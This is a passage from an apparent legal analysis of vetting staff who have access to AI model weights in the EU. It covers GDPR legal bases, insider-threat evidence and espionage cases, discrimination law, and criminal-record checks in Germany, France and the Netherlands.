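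Ordinary vetting questions can reveal such information, though few developers would set out to collect it. In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held in 2022 that publishing the name of someone's partner can indirectly disclose that person's sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. Vetting forms often ask for a partner's name. Questions about gambling or drinking can reveal information about health. Article 9 does not list nationality, but an employer worried about foreign espionage who asks where an applicant's grandparents were born is very close to asking about ethnic origin.

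An exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves, such as a photograph from a union rally that an applicant might post on a public profile. An employer relying on this exception would still need a basis under Article 6, and union membership has no bearing on whether someone will steal a model. The practical solution is to tell whoever runs the check exactly what to look for and to leave everything else out of the report, because a vetting firm that sends back a general profile has already collected too much.

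### National employment rules

Article 88 allows national workplace rules in the form of laws or collective agreements, including works agreements. The purposes it lists include recruitment and protecting the employer's property, so a country could in principle use it to write a proper vetting law for AI developers.

Such a law has to do more than repeat the GDPR, as the dispute in Hesse shows. The state's education ministry argued that it could livestream lessons without the teachers' consent, because a state law allowed employers to use staff data where the employment relationship required it. The CJEU observed that the state law appeared merely to restate a condition already in Article 6. A rule under Article 88 must also include specific measures to protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly regarding transparency, transfers of data within a corporate group and monitoring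 at work. National courts must disregard a rule that does not meet these requirements, unless it qualifies as a legal basis under Article 6(3), which covers legal obligations and public tasks.

The judgment matters well beyond schools because, when the Court ruled, Germany's federal data protection act contained a provision for employers, section 26(1), worded almost identically to the one in Hesse. A developer in Munich that justifies its vetting by that provision alone takes a considerable risk. It is safer to rely on Article 6(1)(f) directly and treat national rules as further limits. The same caution applies to old compliance manuals, many of which cite national provisions that nobody has tested against the judgment.

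### Notice, impact assessment, storage and transfer

Under Articles 13 and 14, the employer must tell people what data it collects, why, and on which legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must name them. It must also say who will receive the data, how long it will keep them, and whether it will send them outside the EU. If the information comes from someone else, such as a former employer, it must identify the source and normally notify the person within a month. It makes sense to give the applicant in Munich all of this information before the first phone call. The employer should not claim in the notice that EU law requires the check, because that would be untrue and would make the applicant think they had no right to object.

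Vetting will usually also need an impact assessment under Article 35. The EU authorities' 2017 guidance lists nine signs of high risk, any two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. Vetting meets at least two, because it evaluates people and the guidance counts employees as vulnerable due to their dependence on the employer. A developer that vets 115 people should therefore carry out an assessment even though the number is small. The assessment must describe the checks, explain why they are necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people concerned and the measures that reduce them. The legitimate-interests test already covers much of this. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the employer to consult the data protection authority before vetting begins.

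No article of the GDPR sets a fixed storage period, but most vetting documents are needed only briefly. Once the security officer has confirmed a work history, the employer need only keep a note of the date, the checks and the outcome, and can delete the notes from the phone calls. For a rejected applicant, the employer can reasonably keep the file until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed. Reporting to the AI Office doesn't require keeping more. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires signatories to describe their security measures in the Model Report, and a company can do that by describing the vetting procedure and stating how many people it covered.

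Many signatories have an American parent that will want to see the results. Even within the same group, the parent needs its own legal basis for receiving the data, and the transfer must also comply with the GDPR's rules on exports. Opening a file stored in Munich from San Francisco counts as a transfer. The usual mechanisms are standard contractual clauses drafted by the Commission, or a Commission decision that the recipient's country protects data adequately. The Commission adopted such a decision in 2023 for American companies that certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Many companies also sign the clauses because the CJEU struck down both of the framework's predecessors.

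It is better for the German subsidiary to keep the details and send the parent only the word "cleared" and a date, which is all the parent needs to know whether it may switch on an engineer's access. The GDPR still applies to the transfer, since "cleared" next to a name is personal data, but sending less makes the necessity test far easier to pass.

### When the justification weakens

A developer can't rely indefinitely on a single legitimate-interests test, because its case rests partly on the Code's security duty, which can end. Once the developer has published a model's weights, theft is no longer a risk, so protecting those weights can no longer justify vetting anyone.

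The legal basis for vetting is less clear once a model becomes less capable than one that anybody can download. The Code then exempts the less capable model, but its owner may still want to keep it secret for commercial reasons. A commercial interest can be legitimate, though it weighs less than preventing the misuse of a dangerous model. A phone call to a former employer would probably still pass the balancing test, but a more intrusive check might not. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models' capabilities, so a company that wants to continue vetting can argue for some time that its model is still more capable.

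Most engineers move from one model to the next, and the newer model gives the employer a new reason to check them. That reason can lapse for those who stay behind, such as an engineer who maintains an old model for a few remaining customers. The employer should link each vetting record to the models that the person can access and review the record when one of those models leaves the Code's scope. If no protected model remains, the employer should stop repeating the checks and delete anything it has no separate reason to keep.

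### Where the GDPR reform stands

The GDPR rules may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, including the AI Act. It aims to reduce companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text, so the current GDPR still governs vetting.

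Of the Commission's proposed changes, the new definition of personal data could have mattered most for staff data. Information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. An American parent company that received vetting results under code numbers might then have fallen outside the GDPR. The member states want to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would instead add wording to clarify pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person.

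Trade unions are worried about other parts of the package. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. One disputed change would let companies refuse people's requests for a copy of their own data if they consider the requests abusive, including some made for purposes other than data protection. A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake in the vetting file could then find it harder to see the file before going to court. The Commission did not propose to change Article 10, so under its text a developer would still need a national law before it could check anyone's criminal record.

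## Choosing checks that fit the risk

Under the GDPR, an employer may run only the checks it needs against a specific threat, so it has to know how people become insiders. The published evidence suggests that most insiders are honest when they join. A background check at hiring might expose an applicant with a false CV, but it can't identify an honest engineer who will sell secrets six years later.

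### When insiders turn

In three-quarters of the cases in the Insider Data Collection Study, the employee had no malicious intent on joining and changed loyalties later, according to *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). This is the most quoted figure, and ProtectUK's *Personnel and people security* (2020), guidance from the British police, gives it as "over 75%". Many of the employees had worked for the organisation for years before they took advantage of their access. NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), published the study in 2013. It analysed cases from the UK and overseas to find out how and why each happened and what could have prevented it, according to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*.

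The other quarter were not necessarily spies, because someone can join a company planning to steal from it without working for anyone else. The study counts only insiders who were caught, and a skilled infiltrator is probably harder to catch than an angry employee. It covers many kinds of misconduct, few of which resemble stealing a model, and it predates the spread of remote hiring. The figure is a good reason to worry about existing staff, but it doesn't show how likely it is that any particular insider joined with hostile intent.

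Newer research has found more varied motives. In *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, Whitty (2021) examined 99 insider attacks in the UK by interviewing investigators, managers and colleagues who knew the insider. She found several routes to an attack and several types of attacker besides the disgruntled employee, including "the show off", "the addict" and "the career criminal". Of these types, a background check is most likely to catch the career criminal.

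The evidence on grievances varies greatly with the type of attack. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 incidents of computer sabotage and found that most of the attackers were disgruntled former employees, usually set off by a negative event at work (summarised in PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage*, 2005). But Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), which covers roughly 1,100 malicious insiders of all kinds, reports that only 4.6% showed signs of being disgruntled and that outsiders had recruited or induced 14%. A developer worried about theft should therefore not assume that the thief will be visibly unhappy. Recruitment may also matter more than its share suggests, since Martin and Mercer consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside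 actor, such as a hostile state, to be potentially the most harmful.

### Ding, ASML and the North Korean applicants

Even a perfect background check when Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 could not have found his ties to two Chinese technology companies, because those ties began later. In May 2022 he started copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account, and he uploaded more than a thousand over the next year. During that time he secretly became involved with one of the companies and founded the other. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

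In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing sensitive chip technology to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. He had worked for ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines. Neither his case nor Ding's depended on a false identity or an invented CV.

North Korean IT workers, by contrast, get remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, mostly to earn wages for the state, though some have also stolen data. In July 2025 a court in Washington sentenced Christina Chapman, an American who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, to eight and a half years in prison. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

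KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired one of these workers in 2024. The applicant passed several video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's monitoring software detected it. Background checks are best suited to catching infiltrators, but even then they can fail if nobody confirms that the applicant is the person on the documents.

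### The kind of insider Appendix 4.4(1) is aimed at

Appendix 4.4(1) of the Code is meant to protect weights from insider threats "attempting to gain work-related access with the Signatory". That describes the North Korean applicants well but fits Ding badly, because he had been at Google for about three years before he started copying files.

The listed measure covers employees who already have access, so it requires a signatory to check people it hired before it signed the Code. But a single check that rules out infiltration meets the objective. Protection against employees who are later recruited by outsiders or develop a grievance therefore has to come from other parts of Appendix 4, mainly the limits on access and the detection tools.

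This matters for privacy law as well as for security. A developer that wants to ask long-serving engineers about their finances every year can't cite Appendix 4.4(1) as evidence that it needs to. It can cite the glossary, which lists disgruntled employees among insider threats, and its own Security Goal, but it must then itself explain why a yearly question about money would stop a theft. It is much easier to explain why an identity check on a remote applicant would do so.

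### Checking who someone is and what they have done

ProtectUK calls identity verification the most fundamental pre-employment check. An employer can examine documents and match them to the person, or search databases for traces of the identity and ask questions that only its owner should be able to answer. Examining documents exposes a stolen identity only if someone compares the applicant's face with the document, preferably in person. It seems reasonable to require anyone who will have access to the model weights to visit an office once and collect their laptop there instead of receiving it by post. An honest applicant would have to travel, but this is less intrusive than automated face matching, which uses biometric data protected by Article 9 of the GDPR.

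Employers must also check the right to work. The EU's Employers Sanctions Directive requires them to see a valid residence permit before hiring anyone from outside the Union. This is one of the few checks the law requires. Employers should ask every applicant for proof of identity and nationality at the same stage, because asking only those with foreign-sounding names would risk a discrimination claim.

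Checks on qualifications and past jobs are worthwhile because lies on applications are common enough. Professional Security's *Fighting fraud inside and outside* reported that in 2013 the British fraud-prevention body CIFAS recorded a 71% rise in unsuccessful attempts to get a job through serious false statements or omissions. That figure is old, comes from one country, and counts only the applicants whom employers caught. ProtectUK advises covering at least three years of employment, ideally five, and confirming independently that each university and employer exists. Independent confirmation is important because an infiltrator can supply an accomplice's phone number. References reveal less than they used to, since many former employers confirm only dates and job titles. They rarely mention suspicions they could not prove.

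Sanctions screening compares the applicant's name with lists of people whose assets governments have frozen. EU sanctions rules forbid making money available, including wages, to anyone on the EU list, so an employer has good reason to check. The check does almost nothing to prevent theft, because an intelligence service is unlikely to send an applicant whose name is on a public list. It can also hurt innocent people who share a name with someone on the list, so the company should compare dates of birth before drawing any conclusion. American lists don't have the force of law in Europe, and a US parent company that wants its European subsidiaries to use them needs a separate justification.

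### Searching for an applicant online

Typing an applicant's name into a search engine is so easy that many managers don't think of it as vetting. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on a case involving such a search on 5 June 2025 (8 AZR 117/24). A lawyer had applied for a post at a university in Düsseldorf. The university searched for him online and found that a court had convicted him of attempted fraud, though the conviction was not yet final. He had allegedly applied for jobs he didn't want so that he could claim compensation for discrimination when employers turned him down. The university took this into account when it rejected him but never told him about the search.

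The regional labour court awarded the lawyer €1,000 because the university had breached its duty under Article 14 of the GDPR to tell him what data it had collected about him. The Federal Labour Court refused his request for more. The regional court accepted the search itself because the university had a specific reason for it. A developer that routinely searches for every applicant online would have a weaker case. The award is small, but a company that ran 200 secret searches could face 200 such claims, as well as any fine from a data protection authority.

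The value of a search depends on what the employer looks for. Company registers and professional networking sites can reveal a directorship that an applicant left out or a job that clashes with the CV. Ding pitched his own company to investors in Beijing in November 2023, while he still worked for Google, so a search for outside businesses might have found it. Searching personal accounts is far more likely to reveal someone's religion, politics or health than a plan to steal model weights. A convincing online profile is weak evidence of honesty, because people who apply under false identities create profiles to match.

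The developer can avoid most of these problems by announcing the search in the job advertisement, limiting it to named sources and keeping the hiring team out of it, as with other checks. Whoever runs the search should write down what they looked for. Searching a name can bring up a conviction by accident, as it did in Düsseldorf. Because criminal-offence data has its own rules, the developer needs to tell the person searching not to pass such findings on.

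### Money, outside interests and interviews

Credit checks appeal to security managers because some insiders act for money. NPSA lists financial gain among insiders' motives, alongside revenge, notoriety and ideology. But debt could be common among thieves and still be weak evidence that a person in debt is a thief.

Suppose that one engineer in 1,000 would steal weights, that half of these thieves have serious debts, and that 10% of all engineers do. Among 100,000 engineers, 100 would be thieves and 10,000 would have serious debts, including 50 of the thieves. The chance that an engineer with serious debts is a thief is then 50 in 10,000, or one in 200. For the 115 people on the access list in the earlier example, a credit check would flag 11 or 12, and the chance that any of them is a thief would be about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any trait that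 is common among honest people.

NPSA also considers it "extremely unlikely" that any single indicator will ever reliably identify an insider, and adds that even a cluster of warning signs may have an innocent explanation. ProtectUK suggests financial checks for jobs that involve handling money, but warns that interpreting the results takes expertise. Researchers who work on model weights don't usually handle money, and a credit report exposes much of a person's private life, so a developer would probably struggle to justify one for most of the people on its list.

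The case of David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin who spied for Russia, shows how misleading financial history can be. A London court sentenced him in 2023 to more than 13 years in prison. Smith had reportedly moved to Germany around 2002 because of money troubles and started work at the embassy in 2016. According to NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, money does not seem to have been his main motive, although it became a secondary one. The more immediate strains came around 2018, when his wife had returned to Ukraine and he reported depression and heavy drinking. A credit check in 2016 might have raised a concern about his money troubles, but these had little to do with his later spying.

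A declaration of outside interests suits a case like Ding's better. The company asks whether the person has another job, a directorship, a stake in a competitor or a duty to report to anyone else about their research. A spy will lie, but the company can check the form against public registers and act on a false answer without having to prove theft. These questions are also less intrusive than questions about debts because they concern working life. EU law limits what the company may do with an honest answer. Article 9 of the Directive on transparent and predictable working conditions (2019/1152) stops employers from forbidding a second job outside working hours, although member states may allow restrictions on objective grounds, such as protecting business secrets or avoiding conflicts of interest. Those grounds would probably cover a second job at a rival laboratory, but not one at a climbing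 gym.

In a security interview, a trained interviewer asks about such matters face to face. The interviewer can clear up an odd gap in a CV in two minutes, whereas the gap might count against the applicant in a written process. But people are bad at spotting lies, and interviewers tend to trust applicants who resemble them. The interview also becomes very intrusive if the interviewer is free to ask about family life or politics. Asking everyone the same fixed list of questions reduces both problems. In the earlier example, a developer might reserve interviews for the 35 researchers with direct read access and the 12 people who administer access.

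### Repeating checks during employment

If most insiders turn against their employer after they join, the checks worth repeating are those on outside interests, sanctions lists and the expiry dates of residence permits, because these can change. Many other facts that a hiring check establishes, such as an engineer's doctorate, never change. NPSA also recommends a new assessment when someone moves to a more sensitive role. For a developer, that would be when a researcher who has only used the restricted interface applies for direct access to the weights.

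It is harder to decide whether to look for changes in a person's life. NPSA's list of circumstances that may make someone vulnerable includes bereavement, depression, addiction, debt, friction with colleagues and "ethical concerns". The list is sensible advice for a line manager who wants to help, and NPSA insists that screening must go together with good management and welfare. But using it as a questionnaire for engineers in Paris would create serious legal problems, because several of the items are health data. The entry on ethical concerns is especially awkward for an AI company, because it would flag the employees who worry most about the safety of its models. EU law protects some of them as whistleblowers if they report a breach.

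Employers could instead ask everyone, in a short yearly conversation, whether anybody outside the company has approached them for information. Employees don't reliably volunteer this. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which the American research organisation sent employees three increasingly blatant recruitment messages, modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries, and no more than 39% reported them. Asking directly may reveal some of the approaches that would otherwise go unreported, and the question concerns what a recruiter did, not the employee's private life.

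Repeated vetting is still not a dependable defence. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, helped the Soviet Union read naval messages for nearly 20 years. Camp and Williams mention his case in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, alongside ten lessons that Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew up for the nuclear industry in 2014. One lesson is that organisations should not assume background checks will solve the insider problem, and another is that they should not assume people will read the warning signs correctly. Both lessons come from organisations with far greater powers to investigate their staff than a private employer in Europe has.

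### The checks compared

| Check | Can reveal | Misses | Intrusiveness | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | False or stolen identity | Anyone using their own name | Low | Everyone on the access list, in person |
| Qualifications | Invented degrees | Intentions | Low | Where the job requires the degree |
| References | Invented jobs, hidden gaps | Misconduct that former employers won't discuss | Low to moderate | Last three to five years |
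| Sanctions lists | People whom EU law forbids the company to pay | Nearly all spies | Low, apart from false matches | At hiring, then when lists change |
| Online search | Undeclared companies, contradictions in the CV | Anything not public; fake profiles | Moderate; high for personal accounts | Announced, limited to named sources |
| Credit history | Serious debt | Every motive except money | High | Rarely justified |
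| Outside interests | Second jobs, directorships, stakes in rivals | Interests the person conceals | Moderate | At hiring and yearly |
| Security interview | Reasons for inconsistencies, outside pressure | Practised liars | Moderate to high, depending on the questions | Direct access and access administrators |
| Repeat checks | Changes since hiring | Changes between checks | Rises with frequency | Only facts that can change |
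| Criminal record | Past convictions | Offences nobody detected or recorded | High | Only where national law authorises it |

Contractors need the same checks as employees. If an agency runs the checks, ProtectUK advises the client to write the required standard into the contract, audit the agency regularly and confirm that the person who turns up is the one the agency vetted.

### Foreign states and discrimination law

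Many developers worry most about a foreign intelligence service, but screening people more closely because they have ties to the country concerned risks breaching two EU directives from 2000. Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, and Directive 2000/78 prohibits discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Both apply to recruitment, including selection criteria. They also cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral-sounding rule puts members of one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend such a rule only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

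Asking about birthplace is not automatically unlawful. In 2017 the CJEU considered a Danish credit company that asked all customers born outside the EU and EFTA states, including one born in Bosnia, for extra proof of identity. The Court found no discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. It reasoned that country of birth is only one of the factors that make up ethnicity, and that the rule did not put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

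An employer could cite that judgment to defend asking every applicant where they were born. The judgment would help much less if the employer gave extra scrutiny only to those who answered "China" or "Russia", because the rule would then fall mainly on identifiable groups. Asking about relatives abroad doesn't avoid the problem. The CJEU ruled in 2008 that treating a mother worse because of her child's disability can be unlawful discrimination, and it has since applied similar reasoning to ethnic origin. An applicant rejected because of a spouse's background could therefore have a claim too.

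Under the rules of evidence, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. A vetting form with a box for the parents' birthplace is such a fact, even if nobody at the company read the answer.

Neither directive covers discrimination based on nationality. This gap hardly matters for citizens of EU countries, because Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits discrimination between workers from different member states, and the CJEU has applied that rule to private employers since 2000. A developer in Paris can't prefer French applicants to Hungarian ones because it thinks French citizens are less likely to spy. Citizens of other countries have less protection under EU law, although those with long-term resident status have a right to equal treatment in access to most jobs. National law may protect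 them further, and a court may suspect that a ban on one nationality is really discrimination based on ethnic origin.

States do put pressure on people through their families, and developers can fairly argue that ignoring this would be naive. Directive 2000/78 makes an exception for measures that public security requires, but it covers only measures laid down by national law, which the Code is not. The directive on ethnic origin has no equivalent exception. A developer would have to show that its question is appropriate and necessary, and the evidence for that is poor. The spies in the ten cases that Camp and Williams studied included Germans, Turks, Swedes and Americans. One was Ana Montes, an American citizen and the most senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who spied for Cuba. Screening by origin would burden many honest engineers and still miss people like Montes.

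It is safer to ask everyone about the danger itself. The question "Has anyone put pressure on you, or on someone close to you, to get information from your work?" applies equally to an engineer with parents in Shanghai and one with gambling debts in Lyon. So does a question about payments or promises from a foreign government. If an engineer answers yes, the company can offer help and, if necessary, move the engineer's work to the restricted interface for a while. It should make sure this doesn't amount to a punishment, because that would discourage employees from reporting pressure or offers.

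## Checking criminal records and asking questions under national law

Article 10 of the GDPR leaves criminal-record checks largely to national law, so a signatory with offices in four European countries may have to run four different checks for the same job.

A hypothetical applicant for one of the 35 research posts with direct read access to the weights received a ten-month suspended prison sentence two years ago for copying confidential files from a former employer. It is her only conviction, and few convictions could matter more for this job. If the applicant, the court and the job were all in Germany, her certificate would list the conviction. If all three were in France, her extract would probably be blank. If they were in the Netherlands, an official would read her record and probably refuse her a certificate, without telling the prospective employer why. If they were in Ireland, the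 prospective employer could not lawfully obtain an official record.

### Germany: what the certificate shows

Only the applicant can order her certificate of good conduct (*Führungszeugnis*) for an employer. Section 30 of Germany's *Act on the Central Criminal Register and the Educative Measures Register* lets anyone over 14 apply, and the registry sends a private certificate only to that person. The certificate costs €13 and usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Issue of certificate of good conduct* (2024). A developer that cannot wait that long can let a new engineer start on the restricted interface before the certificate arrives.

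For someone with no other entry in the register, the certificate leaves out fines of up to 90 daily rates and prison terms of up to three months. A daily rate is roughly one day's net income. The applicant's ten-month sentence is above the limit, so her conviction appears on the certificate. It stays there for three years from the date of the judgment, so if she applies again in 13 months, the certificate will be blank. For most heavier sentences, the period is five years plus the length of the prison term.

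If the court had fined her 80 daily rates for copying the same files, the certificate would have been blank from the start. Under section 53 of the act, she could also have called herself unconvicted, even when asked directly. A clean certificate therefore means only that the register holds no recent conviction above a certain severity, and an applicant who has one may still have stolen files.

The certificate can also reveal too much. It lists convictions above the threshold even if they are unrelated to the job, so it would include a prison sentence for dangerous driving. As with other checks, the hiring manager should learn only the outcome.

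Whether a foreign conviction appears on a German certificate depends mainly on the applicant's nationality. If the applicant in Munich were a French citizen, the German registry would ask France for her record and attach it in French, provided French law allows the transfer. A conviction in California would appear only if the American authorities had notified the German registry and several other conditions were met. The German certificate is therefore almost useless for checking an engineer who has spent a whole career in the United States.

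### Germany: lawful questions and the right to lie

The developer can also ask about convictions directly. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *2 AZR 1071/12* (2014) that an employer may do so if, and as far as, the nature of the job objectively requires it. For access to model weights, that would cover theft, fraud, computer offences and misuse of trade secrets, but not drink-driving.

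An applicant who answers a lawful question falsely can lose the job years later. The employer can void the contract for fraudulent deception, but it must prove that the applicant knowingly deceived it and that it would not have hired them if they had answered truthfully. Applicants have to volunteer a fact only if it makes the work impossible or decisively affects their suitability. The hypothetical applicant's conviction might meet that test, but a developer that could ask about it would be unwise to rely on the applicant to volunteer it.

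If the question is unlawful, the applicant is allowed to lie. *Datenschutz im Bewerbungsverfahren* (2025), a guide from the German data protection association GDD, describes this as a settled part of employment law. A right only to refuse to answer would be of little use, because most employers would take silence as a yes.

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied this strictly in *6 AZR 339/11* (2012). The state of North Rhine-Westphalia had offered an engineer a job as a schoolteacher and had him sign a declaration that no prosecutor was investigating him or had done so in the past three years. An anonymous letter later led the state to five closed investigations, two of which he had known nothing about. The state dismissed him in his first months, when German employers normally need no particular reason to do so.

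The court held the dismissal void because it rested solely on the employee's false answer to a question that the state had no right to ask. Prosecutors had closed the cases without a conviction, so the presumption of innocence still protected him, and the central register doesn't record such investigations. The court also rejected the state's assumption that an employer may ask anything no law forbids, since data protection law requires a legal basis for each question. A public employer may, however, ask about pending investigations if they could cast doubt on the applicant's suitability. *Questions regarding past criminal investigation prior to employment*, a summary by the law firm GÖRG, also refers to a "right to lie".

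In the 2014 case, a prison officer had told the prison service that he had no convictions, although a court had given him a suspended six-month youth sentence in 2003 for assault and fraud. The service found out through a security check after hiring him, but it could neither void the contract nor dismiss him, because the period for deleting the conviction had expired before he applied. The court added that the service had no legitimate interest in deleted convictions. A private AI company will struggle to show that it can ask its researchers about deleted convictions when a prison service can't ask its guards.

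A developer probably couldn't rely on section 52 of the *Act on the Central Criminal Register and the Educative Measures Register*, which allows people to take a deleted conviction into account when the security of Germany urgently requires it. The theft of a dangerous model could affect national security, which gives the argument some basis, but "urgently" is a strict requirement and it is hard to see how one company's hiring decision would meet it.

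An employer that asks too broad a question may be unable to void the contract over a false answer. According to IWW's *Anfechtung des Arbeitsvertrags*, the Bonn Labour Court ruled in 2020 that an employer could not void a training contract over an undisclosed criminal matter. The employer had asked a future warehouse worker about investigations of every kind. Juraexamen.info explains that this went too far because not every offence would make someone unsuitable for warehouse work, so the trainee was allowed to lie.

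An American parent company's standard form asking "Have you ever been convicted of a crime?" has the same weakness. The hypothetical applicant could answer no and still keep her job if the court found the question too broad, even though a narrower question would have obliged her to tell the truth. It would be better to ask, "Does your certificate of good conduct list a conviction for theft, fraud, a computer offence or misuse of trade secrets?" This covers only the relevant offences and excludes everything that German law lets her keep to herself. If the workplace has a works council, the employer also needs its consent to the questionnaire.

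### Germany: the uncertain legal basis

The legal basis for asking applicants questions is less settled than the case law on applicants who lie. Employers used to rely on section 26(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act. Since the CJEU's judgment on the Hesse teachers, GDD has assumed that the relevant part of this provision breaches EU law. It relies instead on the contract basis in Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, because it treats a job application as a step towards a contract, taken at the applicant's request.

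That reading of the contract basis is more generous than the CJEU's test in the Meta case suggests. But GDD also argues that an employer can't use legitimate interests to collect information it doesn't need for judging suitability. The two approaches lead to much the same result here, since being trustworthy with confidential files is part of being suitable for this post. A developer in Munich should check that each question would pass under both.

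Processing data on criminal convictions still requires a national law that satisfies Article 10 of the GDPR, and section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the obvious candidate. The judgments of 2012 and 2014 don't supply another legal basis, because both predate the GDPR and rest on older statutes. It is therefore unclear which German provision now allows a private employer to record a conviction.

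The Düsseldorf case about the university's online search might have answered this, but lawyers disagree about what the Federal Labour Court decided. Orrick's *Navigating Employee Privacy* (2025) reports that the court went further than the regional court and found that the university had no valid basis under Articles 6 and 10 for collecting data on the applicant's pending criminal case. GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* says the judgment expressly confirmed the decision of the regional court, which had allowed the search.

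If Orrick is right, even a public university that had to verify its applicants' suitability could not collect such information from the internet, and a private developer would hardly be in a stronger position. However, the same court found that the criminal case raised justified doubts about the applicant. The university therefore had to pay only the €1,000 for the unlawful search, and didn't have to hire him or cover his lost earnings.

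Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, the cautious approach is for the employer to ask only about relevant convictions, look at the certificate and give it back. The employer then needs to record only the date and the words "no relevant entry" in the personnel file. Keeping a copy would mean storing every conviction on it, including the irrelevant ones, on a doubtful legal basis.

The legislature doesn't seem to be in a hurry. The federal labour ministry's draft employee data act, prompted partly by the Hesse judgment, dates from 8 October 2024. Bitkom (2025), the digital industry's association, called the draft too rigid and bureaucratic in many areas. The Bavarian employers' association, vbw, opposes any separate act and considers the existing law sufficient, according to its parliamentary lobby register entry *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes*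 (2024), updated in May 2026. The insurer Allianz objected in the same register that the draft went far beyond section 26, and its entry, *Reform des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2024), still described the 2024 draft on 30 June 2026. The draft had not become law by then, so developers still have to work with the gap in existing law.

### France: a short extract that the employer may not keep

Formally, French law offers the employer even less. The national criminal record has three extracts, and only bulletin no. 3 matters to an ordinary private employer. The applicant can order it free of charge, but Article 777 of the Code of Criminal Procedure forbids the registry to issue it to anyone else.

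Bulletin no. 3 lists unsuspended prison sentences of more than two years, and shorter ones only if the court expressly ordered it. It also lists certain bans still in force, such as a ban on working with children. The hypothetical applicant's suspended sentence of ten months would normally not appear. Bulletin no. 2 contains much more, but it goes only to public authorities and to employers in a few listed fields, mainly work with minors.

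Under Article L1221-6 of the French Labour Code, a recruiter may request information only to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the information must have a direct and necessary link with the job. Article L1121-1 also requires any restriction of people's rights at work to be proportionate. A question about convictions for stealing trade secrets probably meets both requirements for a post with access to the model weights, but the usual American question about any conviction would not.

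Two further articles ban secret vetting. Article L1221-8 requires the employer to tell applicants about its recruitment methods before using them, and Article L1221-9 prohibits it from collecting personal information by means it has not disclosed. Calling an applicant's former colleague without first telling the applicant is therefore unlawful in France, even if the questions are harmless. Article L1221-7, on examining applications anonymously, has little bearing on vetting because vetting requires the applicant's name.

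The French data protection authority, the CNIL, states in its 2023 recruitment guide that an employer may ask to see bulletin no. 3 if the nature of the job justifies it, but may not keep a copy. This follows from Article 46 of the French Data Protection Act, which lists who may process criminal-offence data and doesn't include employers in general. Under Article 226-19 of the Criminal Code, anyone who stores data on convictions in a computer, except where the law allows it, risks up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A security officer who scans the bulletin into the vetting file may therefore be committing an offence.

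This puts the employer in an awkward position if an applicant admits to a relevant conviction. The employer was allowed to ask and can hardly ignore the answer, but it has no clear right to record it. If the applicant later challenges the rejection, the employer will have to explain a decision it kept no record of. The least bad solution is probably to note which question the recruiter asked and that the applicant did not meet the security requirements for the post, without mentioning the conviction.

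French law has no doctrine as explicit as the German right to lie, but the result is similar. Article L1221-6 obliges applicants to answer in good faith, but only when the question is of a kind the article permits. The courts don't expect applicants to volunteer their convictions. A false answer to a lawful question allows the employer to have the contract annulled only if it amounts to fraud (*dol*), meaning a deliberate deception without which the employer would not have hired the applicant.

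### The Netherlands: a yes or no from the state

In the Netherlands, the employer asks the applicant for a certificate of conduct, the *Verklaring Omtrent het Gedrag* (VOG), and does not see any convictions. The employer usually starts the VOG application by choosing a screening profile for the job, and the applicant completes the rest. Justis, the screening authority of the Dutch justice ministry, then compares the applicant's record with the profile and issues or refuses the certificate.

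The general profile consists of separate elements that the employer can select. The elements that fit access to model weights well cover people who can consult or edit computer systems, who handle confidential information, or who know how an organisation's security and control systems work. An employer that also selects the elements for handling cash or looking after vulnerable people will check applicants more widely than the job justifies.

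Justis normally looks back four years, with longer periods for some offences and professions. It first asks whether repeating the offence in this job would put others at risk. If so, it weighs that risk against the applicant's interest in getting the certificate, considering for example how long ago the offence was and how severely the court punished it. The invented applicant would probably be refused the certificate if she had been convicted two years earlier of copying an employer's files, but probably not if the conviction were for drink-driving.

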